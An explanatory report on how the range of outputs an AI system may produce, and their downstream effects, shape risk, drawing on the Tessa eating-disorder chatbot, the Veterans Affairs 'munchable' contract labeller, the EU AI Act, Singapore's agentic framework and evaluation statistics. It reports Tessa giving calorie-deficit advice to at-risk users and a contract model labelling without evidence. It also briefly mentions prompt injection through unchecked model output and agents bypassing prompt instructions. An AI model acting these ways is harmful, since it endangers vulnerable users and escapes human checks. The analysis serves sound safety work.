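Tessa was a chatbot that guided women at risk of an eating disorder through eight conversations about subjects such as body image and exercise. Its developers wrote the replies in advance so they could control them. In *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) report that 2,409 people sent Tessa 52,129 messages between September 2019 and May 2020. During that period, the team read the transcripts to find replies that needed fixing.

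Tessa's script caused problems even though the team had written all of it. Asked when she had felt best about her body, one user answered, "When I was underweight and could see my bones". The prewritten reply praised her for recognizing a moment of confidence. Another user wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends, and the reply encouraged her to keep recognizing her great qualities. Both replies would be harmless after most answers, so reading the list of permitted outputs alone would not have revealed the problem.

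A script is easy to repair. The team replaced general praise with more neutral wording, and used software to choose between prewritten replies based on whether the user's message was positive or negative. From 10 March 2020, they reviewed another 26,305 lines of user comments and found only a few minor errors. Reading all the transcripts took at most 60 hours over six months.

The AI algorithm in Tessa selected sentences but did not write any, so it did not change the set of permitted outputs. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* nevertheless argues that the algorithm's influence on replies meant Tessa was never truly rule-based. Chan and colleagues list the algorithm among their solutions to the misplaced praise, not as its cause.

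A randomized trial had found the chatbot Tessa effective under controlled conditions, according to *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, put Tessa on its website in February 2022. Later that year Cass, the company that operated the chatbot, added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI to write new replies. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), the head of Cass said that NEDA's contract covered the change, but NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that nobody had told the charity and that it would not have approved.

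In spring 2023, NEDA announced that it would close its telephone helpline and promoted its chatbot, Tessa, as a resource. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried Tessa in late May and asked how it supported people with eating disorders. Its tips included "healthy eating habits". When she asked for more detail, it told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week, and that she should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000. HuffPost's *The National Eating Disorders Association Disabled Its Chatbot* (2023) reports that a psychologist, Alexis Conason, received similar advice. NEDA took Tessa down less than a day after Maxwell sent it screenshots.

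Many websites give the same advice to people who want to lose weight. A filter for offensive language would probably have let it through, because the harm depended on who was reading it. The original developers had prevented this kind of reply by writing every sentence themselves. Once the chatbot could write its own sentences, their tests of the script were little help in predicting what it might write.

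Thompson and Cass partly blamed malicious users, citing a 600% surge in traffic. Attacks may explain some of the bad replies, but Tessa's intended users might well ask the question Maxwell opened with.

At least one complaint about Tessa concerned a fixed reply rather than generated text. In October 2022 the chatbot told Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating-disorder charity, to choose "healthy" snacks over a bag of chips. Cass says the advice was part of the script, while Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the original team, denies that the team wrote it. Either way, the safety of a fixed set of replies depends on controlling who can add to it. Michigan Public reports that the snack advice disappeared quickly after the complaint. Removing one sentence is simple, whereas the 2023 failure led NEDA to withdraw the whole chatbot.

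The only published failure rate comes from Thompson, who said in VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023) that 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages, or about 25, were "off messaging". She did not define the term, and nobody outside the two organizations appears to have checked the figure. Gizmodo reports Maxwell's point that outsiders cannot tell how many users received the harmful advice.

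A rate per message also makes the risk to each user look small. In the earlier study of the script, Tessa sent about 44 replies per person. If each reply independently had a 0.1% chance of being harmful, about 4% of such users would receive at least one harmful reply. Harmful replies would probably cluster in conversations about weight, so fewer people would receive them, but those people would receive them repeatedly.

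### A label for cancelling contracts

In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (the Trump administration's cost-cutting office), wrote a program to find contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica (2025) obtained the code and the list of contracts it flagged. The program gave a language model the first 10,000 characters of each contract. The model extracted details such as the contract's value, then in a second pass classified the contract as "munchable" or not, Lavingia's word for one that could be canceled. It gave that label to more than 2,000 contracts.

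Whether a contract is munchable is a yes/no question, so the answer contains at most 1 bit. The model answered it badly for many contracts. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. It labelled contracts for the department's internet service munchable because they were several steps removed from patient care. It found none of the details it was supposed to extract from a contract to maintain the ceiling lifts that hospital staff use to move patients, but still labelled that contract munchable.

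The question was still hard with a limited output, because deciding whether a service was essential, or whether employees could take it over, required information about the department that neither the prompt nor the opening pages contained. The instructions exempted "direct patient care" but did not define terms such as "core medical/benefits". Later revisions probably made matters worse. ProPublica found that the clarifications based on earlier errors all dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag, so they pushed it towards flagging more.

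Reporters could identify many of these mistakes because the model also had to write a reason for each decision. For the ceiling lifts, it wrote that it was "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services", which makes the lack of evidence obvious. Without the reason, the label would have looked the same as a well-founded one. Brandon Roberts, who worked on the investigation, told GIJN, a network for investigative journalists, that having the results as well as the prompt let the team see where the model went wrong. Asking for a free-text reason enormously enlarges the set of permitted outputs, as it did on the complaints form, but here it made the label, the closed part of the output, easier to check.

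#### How much the label mattered

Lavingia passed the list to department employees with the munchable contracts at the top, and said that no contract was cancelled without human review. The department describes several rounds of review by its staff, but employees told ProPublica that they often could not see who made the final decision. Earlier that year, before Lavingia arrived, employees sometimes had little time to defend a contract (one recalled getting a few hours), and an internal email limited the justification to 255 characters. There is no direct evidence that reviewers of his list worked under similar limits, but if they did, they would have had little chance to correct the model.

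ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts on the list that the department had cancelled. One was for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research, and another was for tools to help nurses measure and improve care. These cases do not prove that the label caused the cancellations. The department says it ended nearly 600 of about 76,000 contracts, or 0.8%. At that rate, about 16 of any 2,000 contracts would have been cancelled anyway. Two dozen is not much more, but the true number may be higher because the department has not given a full account of what it cancelled. ProPublica later reported that two senators had asked the department's inspector general to investigate the cancellations and their consequences for veterans.

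A clerk at the complaints office who reviews a refund frozen because of a fraud label needs the resident's message, the payment record and enough time to decide whether the label is wrong. Without them, the clerk can't properly check the label, but the review would still count as a safeguard in a usage log.

### Failures per use

Tessa and the contract labels show how both generated text and a yes/no decision can fail in practice. Developers can use these cases to write tests, for example by repeating Maxwell's questions after every software update. But two cases don't show how often such failures happen or whether they are more common in open systems. Working that out requires counts of both failures and uses, and the available records rarely contain both.

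| System | What the model or script could produce | Uses counted | Failures counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tessa after repairs to the script | Prewritten replies | 26,305 lines of user comments | "Several minor errors", judged without a fixed standard |
| Tessa with generated answers | Prewritten and new replies | More than 25,000 messages | 0.1%, according to NEDA |
| Woebot's generative version | Scripts and filtered new replies | 2,207 generated replies | None, according to the company's reviewers |
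| Veterans Affairs labels | Munchable or not, with a reason | More than 2,000 flagged contracts | Many errors, but no total |
| Claude's tool calls | Whatever each customer's tools allow | 998,481 calls | Not counted |

Dividing one column by the other would not give a fair comparison. An error in Tessa's script meant a reply that spoiled the conversation, while a failure in the Woebot trial meant breaking one of a few written rules. The users and the people who checked the outputs also differed. The Anthropic study counts safeguards and estimates risk, but does not record whether a call caused harm.

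Collecting incident reports would not fill the gap, because some failures are much easier to notice than others. Maxwell needed only a screenshot to show what Tessa had written. A company that lost its contract could not have known that a model had labelled it. The public learned how the labels worked because a source gave reporters the code. If news archives contain more stories about chatbots than about labels, that may be partly because of who sees the output.

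A better study would randomly assign the same kind of case to different designs, use one definition of harm for all of them and follow each case to its result. It would also have to be large. If free replies caused serious errors in 0.2% of cases and fixed templates in 0.1%, the complaints office would need about 23,500 complaints in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 1,000 complaints a week, the comparison would take 47 weeks, and the supplier might well update the model in that time.

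## How openness changes risk, and how laws and frameworks classify it

Before choosing a design, the complaints office can work out what each kind of output tends to get wrong, who would notice, and how long they would have to stop the damage. It cannot wait 47 weeks for a comparison of failure rates.

### What goes wrong with each kind of output

| Output | Typical errors | Who is likely to notice | Time to stop the effect |
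| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label | Wrong or unequal decisions across many cases, with no sign of doubt | The person affected, if they learn of the decision and it hurts them; otherwise an auditor | None if software acts on the label |
| Form | False values of the right type | Someone who compares the field with another record | Until a person or program uses the field |
| Free text | Invented facts, harmful advice, other people's data | The reader | Until the text goes out |
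| Action | Wrong payments or changes, which later steps build on | Software that checks the call, or whoever reconciles the accounts afterwards | None once the call has run, unless someone can reverse it |

A label doesn't show how certain the model was, so the office receives the same "yes" whether the model gave it a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. An overall error rate can also hide unequal treatment. If the model mislabels 3% of claims from 90% of residents and 23% of claims from the other 10%, its overall error rate is only 5%.

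Complaints reveal only some of these errors. A resident with a frozen refund has a reason to write in, but someone whose fraudulent claim got through will keep quiet. An office that adjusted its label in response to complaints would therefore make it steadily more lenient, whether or not that made it more accurate. (The revisions to the Veterans Affairs prompt were one-sided in the opposite direction.)

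Form validation catches values of the wrong type, but not false values of the right type. Checking values against the city's records can catch some of these. If the city has issued 200,000 permits and an eight-digit field allows 100 million numbers, a number the model made up at random would match a real permit only once in 500 times. But a lookup of charges would wrongly accept "3 March" as the date of the second charge, because the city did charge the resident that day. Such errors are more likely when a field is required and the complaint doesn't contain the answer, because the model has to enter something unless the form allows "not stated".

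Fields that accept text carry another risk, which the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man describes in its guidance on handling model output. If software inserts a model's text into a database query or web page without checking it, a malicious prompt can lead the model to write something that runs as a command. The model would then cause an action just by filling in a form, even though nobody gave it a tool.

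Free text can go wrong in too many ways to list, so the main safeguard is having a person read it. A clerk who spent two minutes on each of 1,000 letters a week would need about 33 hours. Software can search a letter for another resident's address, but it will probably miss an invented refund policy or, as with Tessa's diet advice, a sentence that is harmful only to the person receiving it. The city can correct a letter after sending it, but by then the resident may have read it.

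Errors in actions can compound. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads later steps to order too much or too little stock. Agents also work too fast for people to catch every unauthorized action, and people who have to approve a constant stream of actions may stop looking closely. Some actions are easy to undo, such as scheduling a meeting, while others create obligations, such as signing a contract. An organization can delay an agent's actions so that people have time to cancel them. For example, if the agent puts refunds in a queue that the bank processes at five o'clock, a clerk can still cancel one at four.

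A required output form can also weaken a model's refusals, so the office should test refusals in the form it plans to use.

### Two factors

Over *n* cases, the expected harm from a system is

expected harm = *n* × Σ *p*(*y*) × *h*(*y*),

where *p*(*y*) is the probability that the model produces output *y*, and *h*(*y*) is the average harm that *y* does before someone or something stops it. The permitted output set determines which outputs can appear in the sum, and the downstream effect determines *h*. Risk depends on at least these two factors. It also depends on the model, through *p*, and on the number of cases.

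| Design | Permitted outputs | Effect before a person or another check intervenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes/no label | Two | "Yes" stops a payment that the city may owe |
| Choice among five categories | Five | A wrong choice delays the complaint until the department passes it on |
| Form with fixed fields | Too many to read, though rules can check each field | A false value enters the database, where later steps may rely on it |
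| Short answer | Any phrase | None until the clerk uses it |
| Free reply, approved by a clerk | Any letter | None until the clerk approves it |
| Free reply, sent automatically | Any letter | The resident may rely on a false promise or receive someone else's data |
| Agent | Any series of calls to its tools, including any text in its messages | Money moves, records change and messages go out |

The agent is high on both factors. The free reply appears twice because removing the clerk changes the reply's effect but not what the model may write.

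The Isle of Man guidance sorts uses almost entirely by effect. It calls drafting text for human review safer, and treats anything that runs code, changes systems, queries databases or sends messages automatically as higher risk. Effect is a good first thing to check in a design, but among systems with the same kind of effect, risk also depends on which outputs the model is allowed to produce. If the office sends replies automatically, a model that writes its own letters can disclose an address or invent a policy. A model that can only choose one of 32 standard letters written by clerks may send the wrong one, but it can't do either of those things.

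Human review reduces harm only if the reviewer can recognize an error in time. In *Risks Create a Doubly Jagged Frontier of LLM Productivity Gains*, Chawla, Singh and colleagues asked six language models to rate the productivity gain and added risk of using a model for 609 tasks in computer occupations, assuming that an expert would work alongside it and check its output. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average gain for an occupation ranged from 2.70 to 4.13, and the average added risk from 1.50 to 4.16. The riskiest occupations were mostly in security, where an expert may not notice a missed intrusion until it has done damage. This is weak evidence, because the scores are models' estimates and six human experts checked only some of them. But it fits the office's situation, where a clerk can easily correct a date but may be unable to tell whether a fraud label is right.

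### Does more openness mean more risk?

A system limited to a few possible outputs can be riskier than one that writes free text. Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026) give an example of each in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*. The first system decides whether a particular law applies to a situation the user describes. Its output is essentially yes or no, but they rate it as high risk because users with little legal training can't check the answer, and a wrong "no" could lead a company to break the law. The second reviews the written requirements for an engineering project and suggests new wording in free text. They rate it as low risk because an engineer has to approve every change.

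The two examples show that we can't rank systems by risk from the permitted set of outputs alone. But they also differ in who checks the output and how much harm an error would do, so openness could still increase risk if everything else stayed the same.

A stricter test changes only the set of permitted outputs. Suppose the office adds a third option, "unsure", to its yes/no label, and sends those cases to a clerk. In a batch of 1,000 complaints, 900 are clear and the model mislabels 1% of them. With two options, it also mislabels 30% of the 100 unclear ones, for a total of 9 + 30 = 39 errors. If it answers "unsure" only on 80 of the unclear complaints and still mislabels 30% of the remaining 20, it makes 9 + 6 = 15 errors. The permitted set has grown by half and "yes" and "no" have the same effects as before, but the number of wrong labels has fallen by more than half. However, the clerks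 have 80 more cases to handle and will make some mistakes too.

The benefit depends on whether the model uses the new option at the right times. A version of DeepSeek R1 recognized 58% of the cases in which no other option was correct. If the office's model answered "unsure" on the same share of unclear complaints, it would still make only about 22 errors.

The claim does hold for the worst case. If every output in a set *S* is also in a larger set *S′*, and each output does as much harm in one system as in the other, then

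max<sub>*y* ∈ *S*</sub> *h*(*y*) ≤ max<sub>*y* ∈ *S′*</sub> *h*(*y*).

Adding permitted outputs can't make the worst one less harmful, which is why the argument for low-bandwidth oracles focuses on what they can't output. But it can lower expected harm by giving the model a better option than guessing. It can also change how much harm the existing outputs do, as when a written reason helps a clerk notice that a label is wrong. An office should therefore be more willing to add an option to refer a case to a person than a tool that moves money, even if each adds only one permitted output.

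### EU law on models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system partly by its outputs. The definition lists "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" (quoted in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026). This list covers all six designs and doesn't rank the outputs by risk.

The form of the output matters more in the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which companies can build into many products. The European Commission issued guidelines in 2025 on which models count as general-purpose. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10<sup>23</sup> floating-point operations (individual calculations) and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. That much computation is typical for a model with a billion parameters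 trained on a large dataset. The Commission chose these types of output because they let a model generate content flexibly for a wide range of tasks. A model built only to sort complaints into five categories would not qualify, no matter how much computation its training used.

Openness therefore helps decide a legal category here, but only roughly, since a model either generates one of the listed kinds of content or doesn't. The test is also only indicative, so a model above the threshold may fall outside the rules if it lacks generality, and one below it may fall within them if it can do many tasks well. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that the Commission raised the threshold from 10<sup>22</sup> after a consultation and calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

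The test applies to the model, so it gives the same result for every design at the complaints office. The model is capable of writing letters even when the office's software restricts its output to a yes/no label. The resulting duties, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data, fall on the company that supplies the model.

### EU law on uses

The Act separately imposes stricter rules on high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the areas on that list include education, employment, credit scoring, pricing of life and health insurance, law enforcement and migration.

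Many systems in these areas produce only a score, a ranking or a category. A number that helps a bank decide on a loan comes under the high-risk rules, while a chatbot that writes poems in any style does not. A parking refund doesn't obviously belong to any area on the list, so the office's fraud label would probably fall outside these rules. The same yes/no output would be more likely to come under them if it decided which job applicants got an interview.

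Classification depends on the intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, contracts and advertising. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of its purpose. A sentence excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. An organization that repurposes a general system for a high-risk use can also take on the provider's duties. These rules put many flexible systems in the high-risk category because their stated purpose is broad, but a system with a broad purpose can still have a small permitted set of outputs.

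According to the draft guidelines quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), human involvement, such as adding a reviewer, "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", because it can't change what the system is for.

#### The exemption for narrow tasks

Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems whose use is on the list. To qualify, a system has to do at least one of four things:

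- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing human assessment;
- prepare for an assessment.

The law firm Freshfields lists turning unstructured text into structured data and classifying documents as examples of narrow procedural tasks. These resemble the complaints form and the choice among five categories, and they are the closest the high-risk rules come to favouring constrained outputs. However, the exemption for such tasks depends on the output's role in a decision, not its length or format.

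If a company uses a model to copy qualifications and dates from job applications into a form, that use might be exempt as a narrow procedural task. If the company then connects the form to software that ranks the applicants, the exemption may no longer apply, even if the model's outputs stay the same. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, explains that a component isn't exempt when the combined outputs of a larger system materially influence a decision about an individual, and that this includes agents. Freshfields notes a limited exception for components that are genuinely separable and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

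Profiling also rules out the exemption. According to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*, a system on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling broadly means using automated processing to evaluate personal characteristics such as reliability or performance at work, so a system that outputs only a single score could qualify.

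These readings come from a draft, and even the final version will not bind courts. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* reports that the Commission presented the draft on 19 May 2026, took comments until 23 June and set no formal timetable for adopting it.

#### Current dates

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the following dates.

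| Rules | Application |
| --- | --- |
| Duties of companies that provide general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025, with Commission fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI, and marking generated content | Since 2 August 2026, though providers of generative systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to add the marking |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
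| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |

The Act's duties to inform users and mark content apply to conversation and generated material, so a free reply is more likely than a yes/no label to trigger them, though they require only disclosure.

The high-risk dates are fixed, whether or not the technical standards are ready. They were postponed partly because those standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and, by the time of that update, had published one of the requested standards, on quality management. A company preparing a scoring system for 2027 therefore knows when the rules will apply but lacks most of the standards that would help it show compliance.

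### Singapore: limiting what an agent can do

Singapore's framework is voluntary guidance for organizations that deploy agents. It launched on 22 January, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). IMDA published version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

It separates two properties of an agent. The action-space is the range of actions an agent can take, which depends on its tools and their permissions. Autonomy is how far the agent can decide how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. A programming agent that can search and read any file but change nothing has a small action-space and considerable autonomy. One that can edit files and browse the web, but needs approval at each step, has a larger action-space and less autonomy.

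An agent's action-space is close to its permitted output set. Autonomy is less clear-cut, because it combines limits that software can enforce with instructions that a model may not follow. Elsewhere in the framework, IMDA recommends enforcing human approval through the system where possible, because a model may bypass or "forget" instructions in a prompt.

IMDA treats risk as a function of impact and likelihood. Impact depends on factors such as whether the agent can access sensitive data, whether it can change records or only read them, how many actions it can take and whether those actions can be undone. Likelihood depends on factors such as the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and exposure to untrusted outside systems. These factors distinguish a tool that sends apologies from one that erases files, which the bit count does not.

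In one of the case studies, Dayos, which sells automation software, assessed each type of internal IT request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request once the user confirms, with audits of a selection afterwards |
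| 30% | Corrections to data mappings, failed connections | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, new software releases | Nothing |

The complaints office could do the same with individual tools. Its agent might look up payments freely, propose refunds for a clerk to approve, and have no access to tools that delete accounts.

The case study also shows how a label such as "fully reversible" can mislead. Dayos can reset a password again or withdraw access that its agent granted by mistake, but it can't undo what the wrong person read or copied in the meantime. The user's confirmation is no protection if that user is the attacker, and a later audit of a sample of cases may miss the request. The risk depends more on whether the consequences of an action can be reversed than on whether the action itself can.

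### A matrix of autonomy and impact

Otten and colleagues designed their framework for engineering companies that use language models, whether as agents or not. It has four levels of autonomy. At the assisted level, the user keeps full control while the model improves the user's own work. At the guided level, the model proposes new ideas and a person approves each one. At the supervised level, the model carries out defined tasks while a person monitors it. At the fully automated level, the model acts without oversight.

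The framework combines these with low, medium or high impact, which depends on how much damage an incorrect output could do. This gives one of four risk levels, from minimal to high, each with its own recommended safeguards. The tool that rewords requirements is guided and has medium impact, so its risk is low. The legal tool is fully automated and has high impact, so its risk is high. Otten and colleagues suggest having a legal expert verify the legal tool's answers before anyone uses them, which would reduce its autonomy but leave its yes/no output unchanged.

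The matrix doesn't account for how many cases a model handles. Otten and colleagues compare its two axes, impact and autonomy, to severity and controllability (how easily a person can step in) in established safety standards. Those standards also include exposure, which for a language model would mean how often and how widely people use it. Otten and colleagues mention exposure but don't give it an axis. A label that one clerk consults once a month could therefore get the same rating as one used to decide 1,000 refunds a week, although the second would lead to far more wrong decisions.

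It also has no axis for the permitted set. If the office sent fixed templates and free letters automatically and judged their impact to be the same, both would get the same rating. An assessor could allow for the difference by rating the letters' impact higher, but the framework doesn't prompt this. Singapore's list of factors is more useful for the complaints agent because it identifies specific permissions a developer could remove. The matrix is more useful for the label and the letter, which the guidance on agents doesn't address.

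### Levels without a measure

| Classification | What decides the level | Does human review lower it? | Numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Training compute and type of content | No | 10<sup>23</sup> operations |
| EU high-risk rules | Intended purpose | No, though it can help support an exemption | None |
| Singapore's framework | Access, reversibility, autonomy and other factors | Yes | None |
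| Autonomy-impact matrix | Autonomy and severity of errors | Yes | Autonomy levels 0 to 3 |

Both voluntary frameworks reduce the assessed risk when a person has to approve an output, which makes sense if that person has the time and information to reject it. The contract reviews at Veterans Affairs show why an organization's own description of its review process may not establish whether the reviewer has either. The EU's approach prevents a company from avoiding the high-risk rules by having someone click "approve", but it puts a carefully supervised system in the same category as a neglected one. This seems the better choice for law, since a regulator can read a system's stated purpose more easily than it can find out how carefully a reviewer checks outputs. An office deciding how to run its own system can observe its clerks, so it has good reason to consider review when assessing risk.

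None of the four schemes measures how open-ended a model's outputs are. The only threshold with a unit is for the amount of computation used in training. IMDA lists factors without saying how to score or combine them. The numbers in the matrix only rank levels of autonomy, so level 2 does not mean twice as much freedom as level 1. Otten and colleagues state that their framework doesn't yet measure the maturity of an application, and they leave validating the framework to later research. Two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether wrongly freezing a refund has medium or high impact, and nothing in the framework would show which was right.

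The free-text "reason" field made the permitted set of the office's form far larger, but adding it would not necessarily change any of the four classifications. Leaving them unchanged would be reasonable if only a clerk used the reason, but it would be a serious omission if a developer later passed the text to the agent as an instruction.

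## Which evaluation methods suit which outputs

The office has to find out how often the complaints system goes wrong, whatever risk level a framework assigns to it. The right method depends on what the model returns, because a program can score 10,000 labels in seconds, while a clerk may need two minutes to judge one letter.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made a similar distinction in NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks that it published in January 2026. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft describes these benchmarks as most useful for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable, and less useful for tasks that are subjective, keep changing or involve a person. By that standard, they suit the office's label and form better than its letters. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices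 for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, also acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective.

### Labels, forms and short answers

The basic tool for evaluating labels is an error table, often called a confusion matrix. Suppose clerks check 1,000 refund claims and find that 20 are fraudulent.

| | Model flags the claim | Model does not flag it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 fraudulent claims | 18 | 2 |
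| 980 honest claims | 49 | 931 |

The model classifies 94.9% of the claims correctly, but labeling every claim honest would be correct 98% of the time, because fraud is rare. Of the 67 frozen refunds, 49 (73%) belong to honest residents. Accuracy alone doesn't show either fact, so the office should report the table's error rate for each row and repeat the table for each district.

If the model returns a probability with each label, the office can check its calibration by testing whether labels with a stated probability of 95% are right about 95% of the time. If the office accepts 200 such labels without review and only 160 are right, it has 40 errors instead of the expected 10. Good calibration isn't enough, because if 2% of claims are fraudulent, a model that gives every claim a 2% chance of fraud is perfectly calibrated but can't tell one claim from another. Several providers withhold token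 probabilities, so the office may have to ask the model how confident it is and check the calibration of those answers too.

Both methods depend on the reference labels. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, notes that two evaluators who use the same labels and metric will compute the same accuracy, but that the labels can be ambiguous or wrong. If the office used past decisions as labels, and clerks had been too suspicious of one district, a model that copied their bias would score well.

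For forms, software first confirms that the output parses and follows the schema, then compares each field with the city's records. The office should report the two results separately, because a formatting failure and a false date need different repairs. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, recommends testing formatting skill on its own and allowing retries, so that formatting errors don't distort the measure of task performance.

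Average accuracy per field can be higher than the share of forms that are entirely right. If each of four fields is right 97% of the time and the errors are independent, only 0.97<sup>4</sup>, or 88.5%, of forms have no errors. The test set should also include complaints that leave out a date or permit number, with "not stated" as the correct value, so the office can see whether the model invents one.

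Short answers can be compared with a reference, but exact matching rejects "March 5" when the reference is "5 March". Measures of word overlap are more lenient, but they can give a wrong answer a high score. For example, "The second charge was on 3 March" shares six of its seven words with the correct answer, "The second charge was on 5 March", even though the date is wrong. For dates and amounts, evaluators can convert answers to a standard form before comparing them. For less regular phrases, answer matching by a second model works better, provided that the reference is correct and covers every acceptable answer.

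### Letters: rubrics, raters and judges

Many different letters could be good replies to the same complaint, so evaluators can't compare a letter with a single reference. They usually write a rubric, a list of criteria that defines what a response must do to earn each score. Raschka recommends scoring each criterion separately and adding explicit checks for serious failures, because an average can hide them. A letter that scored 5 for tone, clarity and completeness but 1 for accuracy would average 4 out of 5, even if it promised a refund the city doesn't owe.

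People can apply a rubric, but their time is expensive. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, expert scoring cost about $1.50 per response per expert. At that price, having three experts score 3,000 letters would cost $13,500.

An LLM judge is cheaper than human raters but less reliable in some ways. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) lists several problems found in earlier research: the order of the responses can affect a judge's scores, judges favour their own writing, and a judge's scores can be highly repeatable but correlate only weakly with people's. Randomizing the order and hiding which model wrote each response help with the first two problems. Detecting the third requires comparing the judge's scores with human ratings.

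How well model judges match people seems to depend partly on the rubric. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five model judges with three people on the same answers to cultural questions. On a rubric for task quality, which the paper treats as verifiable, the correlation between judges and people was 88% as high as the correlation between one person and another. On two subjective rubrics, it was 58% and 66% as high. The office could therefore trust a judge more to check whether the amount in a letter matches the payment record than to decide whether the letter is considerate.

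The paper also identifies a common mistake, which is to compare a judge with the average of several raters but compare the raters only with each other. Averaging cancels out some of the raters' individual errors, so the average is easier to agree with than a single rater. The judges in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* appeared to exceed the human level on task quality under this mismatched comparison, but the advantage disappeared in a like-for-like one. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) makes the same mismatched comparison, so its conclusion that its judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other is probably too generous.

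A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, although *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* also treats agreement between people as a practical ceiling for a judge. If two raters are each right about 90% of yes/no questions and err independently, they agree 82% of the time, while a judge that was always right would agree with each of them 90% of the time. Something similar may have happened in *FinResearchBench II* (2026), where agreement on 4,052 judgements about financial reports averaged 84.8% between models and experts and 81.1% between experts.

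Several judges cannot replace human labels. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying a rubric without human labels made judges agree more with each other but not with people. Disagreement between judges is more useful than agreement. In *FinResearchBench II*, the three experts also disagreed on 60.2% of the 616 items that split the three models, so the office could send such items to a clerk.

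### When a test finds no failures

Suppose the office reads 300 letters and finds no serious failures. If the true failure rate is *r* and the letters are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *r*)<sup>300</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 1%, so at 95% confidence the test rules out only rates above 1%. The general shortcut is the rule of three:

upper limit ≈ 3/*n*,

where *n* is the number of independent runs without a failure. An office that sends 1,000 letters a week could pass this test and still send ten bad ones every week. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes 3,000 letters.

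The runs must also resemble real use. Three hundred letters, thirty for each of ten complaints, are weak evidence of how the model would answer an eleventh. If a judge reads the letters and catches only 90% of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to 3/(0.9 × 300), or 1.1%.

### Correcting a judge's count

When a judge does flag some letters, its count includes false alarms and leaves out the failures it missed. The correction needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of bad letters that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of good letters that it passes. If θ is the true share of bad letters, the judge will flag a share

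*p* = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 5% of letters, then

θ = (0.05 + 0.97 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02/0.87 ≈ 2.3%.

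In a batch of 1,000 letters, about 23 would be bad, and the judge would flag 21 of them along with 29 good ones. That makes 50 flagged letters, so the uncorrected figure of 5% is more than twice the true rate.

When failures are rare, the estimated true rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. With a specificity of 0.98 instead of 0.97, the same 5% flag rate would imply a true rate of 3.4%, and with 0.96 it would imply 1.2%. At 0.94 the formula gives a negative rate because false alarms alone would produce more flags than the judge raised.

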